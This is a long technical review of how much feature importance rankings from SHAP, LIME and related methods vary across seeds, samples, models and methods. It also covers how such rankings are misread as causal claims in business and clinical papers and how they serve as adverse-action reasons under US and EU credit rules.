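Sampling noise is the easiest source of variation to reduce, because the analyst can draw more samples. Caraker and colleagues repeated SHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on breast cancer data with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. With 50 background cases, 11% of the pairs swapped order in more than a tenth of the runs, compared with 4% when they used 200 background cases. For decision trees, an exact version of SHAP avoids this sampling.

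More samples won't help if the model is the main source of variation. When Caraker and colleagues retrained the network instead of repeating SHAP, 87% of the pairs flipped that often. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally mattered more than sampling on small datasets, but less on their two large ones.

### Retraining with another seed

Changing the seed often changes the test cases too, which exaggerates the effect of retraining. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on the breast cancer data with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. When each seed also selected different test cases, 162 of the 435 pairs were unstable by the same standard, compared with 102 when the test cases were fixed. More than a third of the apparent instability therefore came from the choice of test cases.

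The seed can also have no effect. If XGBoost uses every row and column to build every tree, training involves no randomness, and all 50 models are identical. An analyst who changes the seed and gets the same ranking may have trained the same model twice. Training on different subsets of the rows made the ranking unstable again, even with a fixed seed.

Random forests do make random choices by default. In *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) compared random seeds 42 and 43 on several public datasets, using different ways of splitting the data for training and testing. When they trained on 80% of the cases in another breast cancer dataset, cell size ranked first with both seeds, but the next four places differed. A different feature came first under cross-validation, which rotates the test cases. In data on 48 people with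 and without Alzheimer's disease, changing only the validation method replaced four of the top five features.

Training a model with two different seeds can show that a ranking can change, but not how often it does. Vos and colleagues therefore propose retraining the model up to 400 times for each person in the data and taking a vote on the most important features. On the breast cancer data, the vote settled after 256 trials. This method handles variation from the seed well, but a vote based on 48 people could still change with a different 48.

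Some rankings barely depend on the seed. In data from elite football, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average correlations between seeds of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. These correlations cover full rankings, so they may hide changes at the top or among similar features. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), full rankings from different training sets had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but correlations within one group of related features were only 0.57 to 0.66.

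### A stability study across 26 datasets

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) ran the broadest test of changing the training cases, in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*. They used 13 datasets for predicting a category and 13 for predicting a number, ranging from 71 samples with 4,088 gene measurements to more than 50,000 blog posts. The importance scores included the coefficients of linear models, the built-in scores of decision trees and random forests, permutation importance, Shapley values, and several methods designed for neural networks.

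For each dataset, they drew 100 random training sets, each containing 70% of the cases, and retrained every model on each one. They then measured how much the top ten features overlapped on average. Any two of these training sets share about 70% of their cases, so entirely new data would probably change the rankings more.

Stability was often low, especially for predicting categories, and varied greatly between datasets. The coefficients of one linear model had an average overlap of 0.81 on tumour data but 0.22 on DNA data. On the DNA data, permutation importance with a random forest scored above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Random forests gave the most stable rankings on average, whether Gan and colleagues used built-in scores or permutation importance, but no method was the most stable in every case.

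High scores mean less on datasets with few features. On a wine dataset with 13 features, most methods had an overlap of around 0.9, but two random orderings of 13 features would have an average overlap of about 0.42 in their top tens. For the tumour data, with over 13,000 features, random orderings would have an overlap close to zero.

Shapley values and the neural network methods were the least stable on average. This may partly reflect brief training, since the networks that predicted categories were trained on only two passes through the data. Caraker and colleagues instead found SHAP more stable than permutation importance in their breast cancer test, with 41% of feature pairs unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. They counted every pair of features, including unimportant ones, whereas Gan and colleagues looked only at the top ten features. An analyst therefore can't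 assume that either method is generally more stable.

### Do accurate models give stabler rankings?

On most datasets, Gan and colleagues found that the more accurate models did not have noticeably more stable rankings. The association between accuracy and stability was statistically significant for only two datasets of each kind, and in one of these it arose because the neural networks did badly on both. On the wine data, the rankings were stable although the predictions were only moderately accurate.

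They also checked whether each method was more stable on the datasets where it predicted better, and found no significant relationships. But with only 13 datasets per comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and all the estimated slopes in the regression tasks were positive. The results are good evidence that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, but weaker evidence that accuracy is unrelated to stability.

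Why a model is inaccurate may matter more than how inaccurate it is. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) weakened random forests either by repeatedly halving the number of samples or by removing features, starting with the most important. After each step, they compared the ranking of the remaining features with the original ranking.

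They began with artificial data in which 20 independent features had known, steadily increasing importance. Removing samples damaged the ranking, especially once the AUC, an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell below about 0.8. Removing features hardly changed the order of those that remained, even when the AUC was between 0.6 and 0.7. The features' scores were hard to tell apart with only 10 samples, where the AUC was 0.68, but remained clearly separated with only 10 features, even though the AUC was lower, at 0.62.

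A simplified calculation in the paper suggests why. Suppose every feature is either present or absent, and a case counts as positive if its weighted total passes a threshold. To learn that feature j matters more than feature i, the model needs borderline cases, in which j would push the total over the threshold but i would not. It needs at least one such case with only i present and one with only j present. If each feature is present half the time, the chance that d borderline cases include both is

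1 − 2(3/4)^d + (1/2)^d

This is 12.5% for two borderline cases and 89% for ten. A smaller sample contains fewer borderline cases, so it may lack the necessary evidence. Removing an unrelated feature makes the outcome harder to predict, but doesn't remove any cases.

The results were less clear on real data. Across six medical datasets, Lee and colleagues found that removing features did less damage than removing samples in three and more in the other three. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, one in each direction. Correlated features probably explain part of this, because when one is removed, another can take over its importance. When the researchers removed correlated features first, 16 of 20 comparisons shifted in favour of the original idea.

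Baruzzo and Di Camillo (2025) reach a firmer conclusion in the published version, which has the same title but reports four real datasets instead of six. They say that rankings stayed stable when features were removed but became less stable when samples were removed. For a medical researcher, this is a reason not to dismiss a ranking from a large sample just because the model predicts poorly. The result is much less reassuring if the missing features are closely related to those in the model.

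### Changing the type of model

Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP rankings for cases where all five predicted the same category. Of 93,510 comparisons between two models, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, and about three-quarters had top threes that differed by at least one feature. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models but 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

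Thackshanaramana attributes this gap to the model types, since trees can represent interactions between features that a linear model cannot. That is plausible, but the study used different versions of SHAP for the trees and the logistic regression. If these versions treated absent features differently, part of the gap came from SHAP. Two models can also predict the same category with very different probabilities, so agreeing on the category doesn't make them equivalent.

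A further experiment probably doesn't rule out random variation in training, although it seems to. Pairs of XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. But the study used XGBoost's default settings, under which the program uses every row and column. Caraker and colleagues showed that the seed has no effect in that case, so each pair probably consisted of two identical models. In a separate comparison, neural networks averaged only 0.55 with each other, so models of the same type can also disagree considerably.

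### Changing the importance method

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues used the term "disagreement problem" for conflicting results from different importance methods. They compared six methods on four benchmarks and, according to Sarpong and Commey, found median rank correlations below 0.5.

More recent measurements also show low agreement. When Gan and colleagues compared methods on the same training data, most pairs had an average overlap of only 0.2 to 0.3 for predicting categories. Many of these methods belong to different models, so the figures combine the effects of changing the method and changing the model. But the models often made the same predictions. Two linear models, for instance, predicted the same category 92% of the time, but their top ten features had an overlap of only 0.34.

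Methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods are trying to measure the same quantity, and that this is not the case for the most commonly reported disagreements. They recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then measuring each method's sampling error. They consider disagreement substantive only if it remains after these checks. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent features and how they count interactions, then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

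Two correct scores can seem to conflict. For an air delivery of 7,301 medical test kits to Nigeria, for example, quantity had a positive SHAP score but a negative LIME coefficient in most of Balfaqih and Arief's models. SHAP compares the prediction for this quantity with predictions for typical quantities, while LIME estimates how a small increase would change the prediction. A logistics manager who read both as "the effect of quantity" could draw opposite conclusions.

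### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

A method can give stable results that are wrong. For example, listing the features in alphabetical order every time would get a perfect score on every measure of stability. Gan and colleagues also tested clustering, where software sorts cases into groups. On data about bee species, one method scored 0.993 out of 1 for stability but only 0.472 for agreement with the true species.

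Making SHAP more stable can also change what it measures. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background with a small, cluster-based summary of the data, which made the scores vary much less between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the large borrower dataset, the top three features differed from those based on the full training data by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with only 6% for random backgrounds. Using the summary changes what SHAP compares against, so these scores aren't strictly errors, but they could mislead someone who expects a comparison with the whole population.

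A method may also be stable because it misses real differences between models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality. With LIME, the top feature was the same for all of them in every test case, which the paper describes as an absence of divergence rather than "active validation". With SHAP, the top feature differed between models. The models may have relied on the same feature, but LIME's agreement alone can't show this.

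Changing the inputs tests the rankings more directly. Balfaqih and Arief replaced the top five features with their average values, and the predicted probability of air freight moved by 18.3 percentage points for SHAP's top five and 16.3 for LIME's. Replacing five random features moved it by only 4.7. The result also held when they used values drawn from real shipments instead of averages. Both methods had therefore found features that the models used. But the models' top fives often differed, and this test does not show which model's ranking best describes freight decisions.

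Repeated runs also share any fault in the data, so the patient identification number in the medical dataset that Ribeiro and colleagues cite could rank first in every run. Even if the data have no obvious fault, a ranking that is stable in one setting may not apply in another. The football study's random forest rankings were almost identical across seeds, but its subtitle reports "limited transferability" from elite leagues to university competition.

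## Reviews of published research: how importance scores become claims about the world

A ranking can describe a model correctly, and stay the same when the model is retrained, but still be wrong about the customers, patients or companies in the data. Researchers often use rankings to describe them anyway. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in business research, then used simulations to test whether such conclusions tend to be right. The revised version covers publications up to January 2026.

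### How often business papers make claims about the data

The review combined two searches. The first, in fields such as management, economics and operations research, returned over a thousand papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME. Wang and colleagues read them until they had 150 that used one of the methods to explain a model. The second search found 56 such papers in leading journals. Without duplicates, the sample contained 181 papers, 94% of which used SHAP.

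In 42.5% of the papers, the authors treated the scores as evidence about how the features relate to the real outcome. The rate was 16.1% in the leading journals (9 of 56 papers) and about 54% among the other papers (about 68 of 125). The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the share of leading journals in the sample, and it isn't a good estimate for business research as a whole.

The 42.5% figure also depends on what counts as a claim about the data. People and a language model both labelled the papers, and the researchers re-examined the cases where the labels differed. The language model's criteria strictly required a paper to draw managerial recommendations directly from the scores, but leniently accepted "X is associated with higher Y" as a statement about the real outcome. The figure is therefore not a count of causal claims. The criteria also required a severity level of 4,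 although the published instructions define only levels 1 to 3, so another team would struggle to reproduce the labels exactly.

Wang and colleagues give several examples in their review. Park and Kim used SHAP scores to say which smartphone features customers prefer. Jiang and colleagues suggested that customers with high values of certain high-scoring features are more likely to leave a company. Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda presented SHAP scores as showing what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and used them to recommend actions to managers. Wang and colleagues argue that a description of a model's predictions is not enough to establish these conclusions. They don't test the conclusions individually, and any of them could be true.

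### Why a correct score can misstate an effect

The review separates claims about direction (whether more of a feature goes with more or less of the outcome) from claims about strength (which features matter most). Three-quarters of the papers interpreted the scores' direction and almost all interpreted their strength, though many of them made these claims only about the model.

Both kinds of claim can be wrong even if the model has learned the real relationship perfectly. In a linear model, a marginal SHAP score is β · (x − mean), so it mixes the feature's coefficient with the case's distance from the average.

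Suppose each extra unit of income raises a customer's spending by 2, and the average income is 10. A customer with an income of 7 gets a score of 2 × (7 − 10) = −6. Wang and colleagues cite the claim that negative values indicate a "suppressive effect" as typical of the literature. But income raises everyone's spending in this example, and the score is negative only because this customer earns less than average. To find the direction of the effect, a reader has to see how the score changes with income. It rises from −6 at an income of 7 to −4 at an income of 8, so the effect is positive.

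Another typical recommendation is to choose features with a positive average SHAP score, on the grounds that they have positive effects. In a linear model, every feature's average is exactly zero if the explained cases are also the background cases, because the distances from the mean cancel out. A positive average would only show that the explained cases differ from the background cases.

Claims about the strength of a feature's effect have a similar problem. In the earlier example about baselines, the two features in the model 3·x1 + 2·x2 get scores of 3 and 8 when a case is one unit above the first feature's average and four units above the second's. If those are also the typical distances from the average, the global scores are 3 and 8 too. The second feature then ranks higher, although adding one unit to the first would change the outcome more.

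This order can still be useful. If a manager can change the second feature by four units as easily as the first by one, the second is the better one to change. But a feature that barely varies in the data will score low however strongly it affects the outcome. A shop that has hardly ever changed its prices could find that price ranks near the bottom, and wrongly conclude that customers don't care about it.

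### Tests against a known truth

Wang and colleagues created 81 artificial datasets of 5,000 cases each to see how well the scores recover real relationships. They wrote the formula that produced each outcome, so they knew the true effects. The datasets differed in the number of features (10, 20 or 30), the correlation between two of them, and the number of squared terms and interactions (products of two features) in the formula. For each dataset, they trained many kinds of model, kept the most accurate one, and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

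Their direction test changes one feature while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the feature's SHAP score moves the same way as the true outcome. For LIME, it checks whether the sign of the coefficient matches. The result is the proportion of changes in which the two agree. Their strength test calculates SHAP or LIME scores for both the trained model and the true formula, ranks the features by each set of scores, and takes Spearman's correlation between the rankings.

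Both tests are lenient. The strength test also uses SHAP to rank the features in the true formula, so a model that had learned the formula perfectly would get full marks even where SHAP puts the feature with the smaller coefficient first. The direction test uses the change in the score, so it would not penalise the negative score of the customer with below-average income. Researchers who read the signs literally would make more mistakes than these tests detect.

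Even so, agreement with the truth varied widely across datasets. It was high on average, and SHAP recovered direction better than LIME, but for some datasets SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5. With five features whose true order is A, B, C, D, E, a correlation of 0.5 could mean the ranking C, B, A, E, D, which puts the most important feature third. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases, which is little better than chance. A researcher with a single real dataset has no true formula to compare with, so they can't tell whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

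In a separate demonstration of what such an error could look like in practice, Wang and colleagues simulated 5,000 people deciding whether to download an app. Their formula put the features on a common scale so that the coefficients were comparable. Concern about privacy had a coefficient of −2.0 and peer influence 0.8, but SHAP ranked peer influence first. A company that believed the ranking might pay for a referral scheme when reassuring people about privacy would have done more. Privacy concern was correlated with technical skill, which had a coefficient of 1.2, so their effects partly cancelled out, and this may have hidden some of the effect of privacy concern.

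### Correlation, accuracy and equally good models

Correlation reduced agreement with the truth more than any other property that Wang and colleagues varied. Squared terms and interactions also reduced agreement, but had less practical effect. The number of features made almost no difference.

The effect of correlation is not entirely due to SHAP and LIME. In a third of the datasets, one feature was an exact copy of another, but the formula gave each a separate random coefficient. Ordinary regression could not have recovered those coefficients either, as with the lender's two income columns. However, each artificial dataset had at most one correlated pair. Business and medical data often have groups of correlated features, so misranking could be more common there.

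Model accuracy also mattered. Wang and colleagues deliberately trained models of different quality and found that a five-percentage-point rise in accuracy went with a 0.104 rise in SHAP's direction score. They conclude that high accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" for importance scores to match the real relationships.

There is strong evidence that a model's accuracy is not enough to make its feature rankings reliable. For each dataset, researchers compared ten models whose accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. In the most extreme example, from a dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. On average, a feature's position varied by about 10% of the length of the list, or two places out of 20.

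The claim that a trustworthy ranking requires high accuracy is too strong. The 81 datasets contained little random noise, so an inaccurate model had failed to learn the formula. With noisy outcomes, even the true formula would predict poorly. In the app demonstration, for example, Wang and colleagues attribute the model's accuracy of only 72% largely to noise in people's decisions. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues also found in their artificial data that a ranking could remain reliable even when missing features greatly reduced accuracy. A model of a medical outcome that depends partly on chance could therefore have mediocre accuracy and still produce a trustworthy ranking.

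### Repairs and a warning sign

None of the fixes that Wang and colleagues tried removed the worst failures. Increasing SHAP's background sample from 500 to 2,000 cases made no significant difference, which suggests that sampling noise was not the main problem. Averaging LIME's results over several random seeds did improve its ranking of features.

They also averaged the scores of the ten accurate models for each dataset. According to the main text, this helped SHAP recover the direction of effects, but according to the appendix, it made SHAP significantly worse at this. The same contradiction appears in the results for LIME's direction scores when averaged over seeds. The paper is therefore not reliable evidence that averaging fixes the direction of an effect.

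Comparing the ten models gave a more useful warning. The more their SHAP rankings agreed with one another, the more closely the rankings tended to match the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 across the datasets, compared with 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging the rankings, with correlations of 0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME, so an analyst has to compare the explanations themselves.

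This check takes little effort compared with collecting new data, but it worked in unusually favourable conditions, because the models had every feature in the formula. In a real study, an unmeasured cause could lead all ten models to give the same misleading ranking. The check was also weaker for direction, where the correlations with the truth were 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

### How clinical papers report rankings

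Medical researchers use the same methods, and some now explicitly warn against interpreting importance scores causally. Three papers from 2026 illustrate current practice, though they cannot show how common it is.

In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) used data on 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment to predict whether a cycle would lead to a live birth. They reported an AUC of 0.762, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.743 to 0.781, but gave no intervals for the importance scores. The woman's age ranked first, with an average absolute SHAP score of 0.494, followed by embryo quality with 0.451. Without intervals for these scores, readers can't tell whether another sample of patients would reverse the top two features.

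Other results in the paper give reasons to doubt their order. When the researchers chose features for the model, they ranked them by "gain", which measures how much each feature improves a model's fit during training. Embryo quality came first and age third. Embryo quality also came first in another SHAP analysis, of a model with the same eight features as the main one.

Fu and colleagues explain the difference between the main SHAP ranking and the gain ranking by saying that embryo quality is more informative at the population level, while age has more influence on individual patients. The scores don't establish this, because the two rankings measure different things and came from different models with different features, so they could disagree without any such biological difference.

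The comparison is harder still because the five levels of embryo quality combine the quality of the transferred embryos with their number. Levels 1 and 3 always mean one embryo, and levels 2, 4 and 5 always mean two. The model also includes the number of embryos as a separate feature, which scored 0.143. The importance of the information these features share may therefore have been split between them, and a single combined feature might have outranked age.

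The paper includes better evidence about the value of embryo data. A model limited to information available before treatment had an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.761 for the full model on the same cases. This comparison, which comes with a significance test, directly supports the claim that information about the embryos improves prediction, regardless of whether embryo quality or age ranks first.

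In a section on interpretability and causality, Fu and colleagues warn that a high SHAP score does not mean that changing the feature would change the chance of a live birth. Their reasons are that other influences may affect both the feature and the outcome, and that several of the features are correlated.

Researchers who warn against reading importance scores as causal sometimes use causal language elsewhere in the same paper. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) studied 233 patients after weight-loss surgery. They say that SHAP scores show neither causation nor the size of a clinical effect. But they write that the analysis "affirms several foundational clinical truths", including that weight regain is a key factor in remission. They also suggest that care after surgery should focus on the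 features that best separate the two groups of patients.

Weight regain had the highest score, at 0.047, but the researchers recorded it at the same time as remission. Regaining weight may bring diabetes back, or patients whose diabetes persisted may have gained weight because of the drugs they took for it. The score would be high either way. Current blood sugar, another feature, is part of the definition of remission, so its importance is little evidence of what causes recovery. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge both problems with timing, and built a second model from features they classed as preoperative. Its AUC was 0.707, compared with 0.889 for the full model on a test set of only 23 patients.

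Algeffari and colleagues' explanation of one patient's prediction shows how an importance score can lead to a doubtful medical claim. The model gave this patient a remission probability of 0.240, below its average output of 0.385. They attribute the lower probability partly to "persisting hyperglycemia", citing a result of 5.5% on HbA1c, a test of average blood sugar. But their definition of remission requires an HbA1c below 6.5%, and this patient's result meets that requirement.

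The model's average output is also surprisingly low, given that 63.1% of the patients were in remission and 36.9% were not. Both oddities would make sense if the output were the probability that a patient was not in remission. Every direction in the explanation would then be reversed, and features described as harmful would be favourable. This is only a suspicion, since other training choices could also have lowered the average, but it is a reason to check the direction of a score against the raw data before accepting a biological explanation for it.

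Algeffari and colleagues tested the ranking's stability by recalculating the SHAP scores on 200 bootstrap samples, which are random samples drawn with replacement from the original data. The top five features stayed the same in 70% of the samples, which the researchers call moderate stability. They don't mention retraining the network for each sample. If they didn't, their test didn't measure the variation from retraining, which was the larger source of variation in the breast cancer experiment by Caraker and colleagues.

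*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) recommends making such tests routine. It advises researchers to repeat SHAP over 1,000 bootstrap samples or several random seeds, and to flag a model if the order of its top features changes substantially. What counts as substantial is a matter of judgement, so it isn't clear whether 70% would pass.

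Zhang and colleagues also advise checking whether the top features make biological sense, ideally with a diagram of the assumed causes. This would catch an obvious fault, such as a patient's identification number at the top of the list. But it could also reject a real discovery that nobody can explain yet, and it would miss a plausible feature that ranks highly for the wrong reason. They acknowledge that establishing causes requires separate methods.

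### What a wrong ranking can cost

The review of business papers counts what authors wrote. It doesn't track what companies did with their recommendations, so it cannot show how many managers acted on a wrong ranking or what they lost as a result.

A laboratory that follows up the wrong gene loses time and money, but the experiment will usually reveal the mistake. Missing the right gene is harder to correct, because if it ranks too low for anyone to test, the follow-up experiments won't show that it mattered. The right gene is more likely to be missed when it is correlated with others, because the model may assign its importance to one of them instead.

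A policy can do more harm, because it may go into effect without an experiment. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that predicts *E. coli* infections among 52,554 intensive care patients. Sex, age, sepsis, the use of sedatives and potassium levels were its most influential features. A hospital that took the list as a set of causes might restrict sedatives to prevent infections. But patients who receive sedatives may be sicker, or more likely to have catheters and breathing tubes. Restricting the drugs would then make patients less comfortable without protecting them. Sepsis could be a result of the infection, since it is the body's extreme response to one. The list may still serve its intended purpose of identifying patients at high risk.

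### Using rankings to propose hypotheses

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about the data, and other methods to test them. This is a reasonable defence of imperfect rankings, because a way of choosing which hypotheses to test can be wrong most of the time and still save a great deal of work.

Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 genes affect a drug response, as in the leukaemia simulation by Chen and colleagues, and that a laboratory can test 20. Choosing at random would find 0.8 relevant genes on average. If a ranking put eight relevant genes in its top 20, the laboratory would find ten times as many, though 12 of the genes it tested would be irrelevant. The ranking would be poor evidence about any one gene but a good way to choose which to test. It would also leave 32 relevant genes untested, so the laboratory should not conclude that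 the genes below the cut-off are unimportant.

The quality of the follow-up then matters more than the exact order of the list. Wang and colleagues cite four studies as examples of good practice, but the follow-up tests in those studies differ in strength. Senoner and colleagues used SHAP to relate production settings to quality in semiconductor manufacturing, then tested their hypotheses in a real application. This is the most convincing of the four, because a test on the real process can show that a hypothesis is wrong.

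Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated their effects with causal forests, which compare similar cases that differ in the feature of interest. This method can support a causal conclusion only if the data include every important influence on both the feature and the outcome. Hanauer and colleagues compared SHAP's results with those of a traditional regression. Agreement between the two suggests that the results don't depend on the choice of model, but both could be wrong if the same important variable is missing.

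Feng and colleagues ranked the predictors of celebrities' visual potential and compared the results with existing theories. Comparison with theory is the weakest of the four tests, because a researcher can often find a theory to fit a ranking after seeing it. The diabetes study runs the same risk, since it gives a physiological reason for nearly every feature near the top of its ranking.

Researchers should also test a hypothesis on data that did not suggest it. Suppose that 20 independent features have no relationship with an outcome. If a researcher tests all of them at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is

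1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Testing only the top-ranked feature on the same data creates much the same problem, because that feature was chosen by comparing all 20. Testing it on a new sample avoids this. But a new sample from the same hospital or company may contain the same hidden influences, and only an experiment that changes the feature can directly test whether it is a cause.

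## Credit and other regulated decisions: when the ranking becomes the official reason

A researcher who misreads a ranking can test the conclusion before anyone acts on it, but a refused borrower usually can't. In the United States a lender must tell refused applicants why it turned them down, and if a complex model made the decision, feature importance scores are an obvious source of reasons. The lender computes local scores for the applicant, keeps the features that counted against the application, sorts them by the size of their scores and turns the top few into phrases such as "length of residence". The applicant sees the phrases, but not the scores, the baseline or the features that narrowly missed the list.

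### The American duty to give reasons

A lender's duty to explain a refusal comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored" (*Comment for 1002.9*). There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

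The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so an applicant may learn which feature mattered without learning which way to change it.

If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose to the applicant up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. These factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy the lender's duty to give reasons for the refusal.

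The CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. These two comparisons can give different main reasons, as in this invented example:

| | Payment record | Income |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 40 | 25 |
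| Average of applicants who just passed | 50 | 40 |
| Average of all applicants | 65 | 45 |

The applicant is 10 points short on payment record and 15 short on income compared with those who just passed, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 25 and 20, which makes payment record the main reason. When a model adds up points, these shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the baseline. The comparison with those who just passed seems more useful to someone who wants to know what they lacked to get a loan, but the lender may choose either. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results, which is a loose standard when the two approved methods can give different main reasons.

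The requirement to report factors that the model scored restricts the choice of SHAP variant. The conditional approach can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use, as it did with body mass index in the health survey. A lender that relied on it could give an applicant a reason that played no part in the decision.

### What is in force in the United States

The duty to give reasons still applies in December 2026, although the CFPB's changes to other parts of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) lists three major changes, and the duty to give reasons isn't among them. The most disputed change removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Four organisations are challenging the amended rule in court. According to Consumer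 Finance Monitor, they did not ask the judge to suspend it during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars about refusal notices on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. One covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and the other covered the proper use of sample forms. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons for refusals, but they have less official guidance on what that means for a complex model.

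On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining how banks use AI, which the government now calls "super intelligence", but it doesn't fill this gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a guide for examiners that creates no new requirements. The framework acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain, but leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also wants independent audits of lending models, which would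 help because an applicant who receives four plausible reasons can't check them against the model.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require more than a list of reasons. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's implementing rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. Showing all the data avoids the problem of a wrong cut-off, since an applicant can spot an error in any feature, but it doesn't tell them which feature to work on.

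### The European rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay, recounts that the case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that the firm had neither explained the assessment properly nor justified its failure to do so.

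According to SmarterArticles, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to tell from the explanation what data about them the firm used and how. The firm must describe the method it "actually applied", and providing the algorithm or a description of every computational step is not enough. A ranking could form part of such an explanation, but a list of the top four features would leave out the rest of the data. The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation should concern the model that made the decision, rather than an average over models that might have made it.

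Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and Article 86 depends on the same definition of high risk. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, therefore gives refused applicants a firmer basis for demanding an explanation.

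None of these rights guarantees that the decision was correct. SmarterArticles cites three researchers in Germany who argue that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision about someone was wrong. SHAP, for instance, divides an output among the input features just as exactly when that output is a serious mistake.

### A fourth reason chosen almost by chance

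Suppose that a lender reports four reasons, and that the fourth and fifth features have true scores of 0.31 and 0.30. The lender estimates the scores by random sampling, which adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each. The error in the difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042, which is four times the true difference. The chance that the fifth feature comes out ahead is

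Φ(−0.01 / 0.042) ≈ 0.41

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The two features therefore swap places in about 41% of runs. If the lender ran the calculation twice for the same applicant, the two letters would give different fourth reasons about 48% of the time.

The same random sample can push both scores in the same direction, so their errors might not be independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the features would still swap in 37% of runs. Averaging 49 independent runs would bring the figure below 5%, so a lender can largely fix this problem with more computation. It could also report both features, because the law does not limit the list to four.

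The swap does little harm if the two features really matter almost equally, since either then fairly describes the model. But the letter lists the fourth reason as a principal one and omits the fifth. If the fifth feature contains a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, the letter gives the applicant no reason to look for it.

### Equally good models that give different reasons

More computation can't settle which model the lender should have used. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022) measured how much this choice affects explanations of credit and insurance risk. For each of two credit datasets and one on car insurance claims, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel trained 1,224 models, including logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network, and kept the most accurate 3%. They also trained the best configuration 100 times, changing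 only the random seed.

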